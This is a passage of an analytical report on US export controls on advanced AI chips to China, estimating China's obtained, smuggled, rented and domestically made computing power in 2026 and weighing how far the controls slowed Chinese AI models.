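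China used its rare earth controls to win another concession that autumn. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on October 30, and China suspended its October rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended its new restriction on companies owned by listed ones from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. For the H200 and similar or weaker chips, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, and it capped the volume going to China at half of what American customers bought. The H200's processing power is about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit and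 nearly seven times that of the H20. It was only a generation behind Nvidia's best chip, so the policy looked rather like the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned.

As a forecast of American policy, "at any price" was therefore wrong, because Washington began to bargain when China cut off rare earths. Bateman was describing Biden's government, though, and a different one did the bargaining. Biden never faced such a cut-off, so nobody knows what he would have conceded.

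Many in Congress still held the view Bateman called restrictionist. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China much as it can block arms sales. The administration also began to tighten export controls again during 2026. Its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had made it possible for Chinese companies to obtain advanced chips through their operations abroad. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department said in weekend guidance that it would enforce licence requirements on those companies wherever they were.

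Chinese companies could still rent American chips over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data centre, without importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing power of 12 million, at one site or across linked sites. About 760 H200s would reach it. Computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media is exempt.

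The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt from this requirement if the exporter meets reporting conditions. The same document formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Treasury had taken the opposing side in the 2022 debate over chip controls.

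John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy. The rule is less strict than that, because BIS will review applications for these data centres case by case, as it does for the H200. A Chinese company may therefore still get permission to rent chips it cannot buy. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

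## What the controls did to China's chips and AI

By late 2026 China had a small fraction of America's AI computing power, but its best AI models were only months behind the best American ones. The controls therefore look like a success or a failure depending on whether we judge them by the chips China could obtain, the chips it could make, or the models it built.

Researchers compare stocks of different chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same total processing power. The H100 came out in 2022 and has about three times the processing power of the A100. H100-equivalents don't account for memory speed, which often matters more than processing power when a finished model is answering users.

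### The chips China obtained

According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, China probably bought about 198,000 A100s in the two years before the October 7 rules, equivalent to some 62,000 H100s. Legal chip sales to China continued for two and a half years after the rules, with Nvidia selling chips it had designed to stay within the limits. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts China's imports of one of these chips, the H20, at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. An H20 has 15% of an H100's processing power, so that is roughly 1.5 million chips.

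Legal sales then nearly stopped, and Washington was only partly responsible. When the United States let H20 sales resume in July 2025, China restricted imports. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the January 2026 rule on the more powerful H200 could permit up to a million chips. By November only about 40,000 had entered mainland China, by the estimate of Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

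Chinese companies rented much more than that abroad, mostly legally. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, puts the rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents for 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out in October, a month before BIS began requiring licences for large rentals, so it may now be too high. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's computing power.

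Estimates of how many restricted chips reached China anyway are less certain. Epoch AI made two and combined them. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It discounted these for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled them up, assuming that only about a quarter of such trade becomes public. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each probably handled. The results were 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

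Uncertainty about the detection rate accounts for much of that range. Epoch AI based its figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at a similar rate. The two methods also share some cases, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote on November 12 that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity had ended up in China (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). The figure comes from the firm's commercial model of where AI chips are made and where they go, and it excludes chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the equivalent number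 of H100s would be higher if some of the chips were newer. SemiAnalysis's figure is well above Epoch AI's central estimate, but it was published more than ten months after the end of the period Epoch AI covered.

Three weeks later, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) offered trade statistics in support. China's figure for servers imported from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for servers sent to China. Much of that gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. The category also includes servers without AI chips. Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers. *No Red Flags* counts at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 and 15 kilowatts per server, $11 billion would buy about 0.4 gigawatts of servers, so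 most of the 1.5 gigawatts still depends on SemiAnalysis's private data.

ChinaTalk counted chips from all these sources, including those rented from Western companies, and estimated a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague instead estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and got 2.8 million, but said this method involved a lot of guesswork. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that its 660,000 is a third of the computing power inside China and 3% of the world's, so China would have had about 9% of the world total at the end of 2025.

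### The chips China made

The October 7 rules were supposed to stop Chinese plants from advancing beyond 16/14 nanometres. SMIC had already passed that point. Analysts had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a much more complex 7-nanometre SMIC processor. Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (2023) that it was "abundantly clear" the controls were failing.

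SMIC did this without the most advanced lithography machines, which the Netherlands had never let it buy. It prints the finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. China bought a lot of such equipment while it could. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's own network of chip plants would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools. It separately forecast that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below would be 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026.

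A wafer is only worth as much as the working chips on it, and large AI chips are hard to make without defects. If defects fall at random, the share of chips that escape them is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate, but at an illustrative 0.2 the formula gives:

- Huawei's 2023 phone processor (1.07 cm²): 81%
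- each half of its 2026 AI chip, the Ascend 950 (about 4 cm²): 45%
- each half of its 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C (about 6.65 cm²): 26%

This helps explain why SMIC began with phones. According to a separate Epoch AI study of Huawei's plans, it is also probably why Huawei made the newer Ascend's pieces smaller. Huawei had got many of the larger pieces from TSMC in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware cites estimates that Huawei illicitly acquired about three million of them in 2024, enough for 1.5 million 910C chips.

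Epoch AI compares the two companies in 2026 as follows. The production figures are median estimates.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their total processing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Operations per second of a leading chip, on 4-bit numbers | 2 quadrillion (Ascend 950) | 13.5 quadrillion (B300) |
| Transistors per square millimetre, in the best process available to each | 113 million | 224 million |

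Huawei makes about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, but they provide less than 4% as much total processing power. Huawei's production also depends on foreign parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make that year, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and half of the 1.5 million use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

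Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, so Huawei may be able to make more AI chips later. On optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei compares better on memory speed, and it is good at linking chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters of 15,488 chips. But chips at opposite ends of such a cluster may have to communicate over shared, congested connections, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well the cluster works.

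Other evidence suggests that chips are scarce in China. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. The 910C had sold out by August 2026, and Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, concluded from satellite images that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has no comparable shortage of buildings or electricity. Its data centres of all kinds have a capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*.

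### The models China built

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3. It said V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed.

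DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, however. Like the A800, the H800 kept the full processing power of the chip it was based on, the H100, and it was legal to sell in China until October 2023. V3 is therefore good evidence that the first chip threshold was badly drawn, but little evidence of what a Chinese company can do without American chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek later tried to train a successor on Huawei's Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

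Other Chinese companies have since caught up with DeepSeek. Everlyn and her co-authors name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the latest in a run of striking models that anyone can download. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that concern about how good Kimi K3 was had prompted US officials to map how Chinese companies rent chips overseas. According to Chinese financial filings cited by Grunewald, Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the filings.

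In December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best public American ones. The real gap may be wider, because the leading American companies have stronger models they have not released.

A gap of months is easier to square with a large gap in computing power than it may seem. Suppose leading companies use four times as much computing power each year, and better methods make that power go three times as far. Both were roughly true in the early 2020s. Their effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year. If a rival improves at the same pace but always has R times less, its delay in years is:

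log R ÷ log 12

A company with a twelfth of the leader's computing power is one year behind, and a company with 29% of it is six months behind. The delay depends on the computing power that goes into a single model, so a country can shorten it by concentrating its chips on a few models. Followers can shorten it further by copying published methods and training on the answers of stronger models.

The chip shortage is harder to avoid when many people want to use AI at once. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, and the chips that serve them are not available for training or experiments. Judging the controls only by China's best model would miss this effect.

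### Sheehan's bet and Scharre's warning

Analysts' predictions about the rules from 2022 and 2023 can now be compared with these figures. Sheehan thought American policy had faced a trade-off between weakening China now and keeping leverage over it later. Chinese chip designers had little reason to work with SMIC while they could use TSMC, and SMIC had little reason to buy Chinese tools while it could buy foreign ones. Chinese suppliers therefore lacked demanding customers whose feedback would have helped them improve. Sheehan expected a ban to push these companies to work with one another.

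In Sheehan's account, Washington was betting that the October 7 rules, by also cutting off American staff and the parts that go into chipmaking tools, would do more damage than the new collaboration could repair. Sheehan was among those who had warned of the risk. He expected a "truly devastating impact" for one to three years and deep but weakening effects in years four to ten. After that, he thought China might emerge with a strong industry free of American control, though he stressed how uncertain this was.

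Sheehan's short-term forecast was too pessimistic about China. China did not have to fall back on older chips, because it could still buy the A800 and H800, and SMIC was mass-producing 7-nanometre phone processors within a year. Sheehan also expected foreign toolmakers to redesign their products to avoid American parts, but Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls. The restrictions began to hurt China later than he predicted, as the stockpiles ran down. Judging by the figures for 2026, Washington is still winning its bet, but the period in which Sheehan thought it might lose has barely begun.

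Paul Scharre argued against the bet in CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023). He wrote that the ability to deny China advanced chips was growing exponentially more valuable, and that using it immediately would waste it. Like the Treasury in 2022, he preferred to keep China dependent for the time being, and he feared that denial would speed up China's drive to make its own chips.

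Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024 but now describes itself as "effectively foreclosed" from the country's data centres. One forecast gave Chinese suppliers about half of the high-end market in 2026. Eric Xu of Huawei says that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

The timing weakens Scharre's argument, though. Two years after the October 7 rules, Nvidia still had two-thirds of the market. Its position collapsed only after Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and Beijing then restricted imports itself. Beijing turned down chips that China was short of, so offering to sell them will not keep China dependent. Scharre could reply that Beijing became cautious because it had been cut off, and the figures can't show whether that is true.

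China still depends on foreign memory, foreign tools and rented Nvidia chips. Patel and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis defend allowing the rentals for much the same reasons as Scharre. They argue that American companies earn the money, and that Washington can watch what Chinese developers do and cut them off almost instantly.

### What would have happened anyway

The United States tried something similar from 1949 to 1994, when it and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. The 2025 article *Hard Then, Harder Now* draws three lessons from CoCom: the list of banned goods keeps growing, the target gets key technologies anyway, and the allies quarrel. In the best-known case, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

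The article also shows how hard it is to measure the success of export controls. The West stayed ahead of the Soviet Union, and a Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics. But the Soviet economy was bad at using the technology it did obtain, and this may have mattered more than the controls. China is much better at using such technology, so controls will probably work less well now, according to the article.

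The comparison with milling machines fits chipmaking tools better than chips. A few milling machines could make propellers for a whole fleet, and a few good lithography machines can produce chips for years. AI needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and more every year, so a leak has to be very large to close the gap.

The effect of the October 7 rules is the difference between what happened in China and what would have happened without them, and much of what followed had begun earlier. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan called for 70% self-sufficiency in core components. Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The rules therefore explain only part of the Chinese effort. IFP argues that Beijing would have kept steering buyers towards Chinese chips whatever Washington did, and that American sales would increase China's total computing power because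 Chinese plants cannot meet demand. SMIC's difficulty in going below 5 nanometres is also largely due to an earlier measure, the Dutch ban on the most advanced lithography machines, which was in place years before the rules.

The effect on computing power is clearer. Before the controls, China provided about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue. If Chinese companies could have bought even a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would have gained 2.3 million H100-equivalents in one year, nearly as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates China has in total. Smuggling and renting have made up for some of that loss, but probably not most of it.

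Nobody can make the same calculation for models. With more chips, DeepSeek and Moonshot might have caught up with the American companies, or they might have had less reason to develop the efficient methods they became famous for. American companies had far more chips and also worked on efficiency, which suggests that a shortage was not essential to developing such methods. If so, the controls probably set China back some months at the frontier, but a lead that small is hard to distinguish from the one American companies might have had without the controls.
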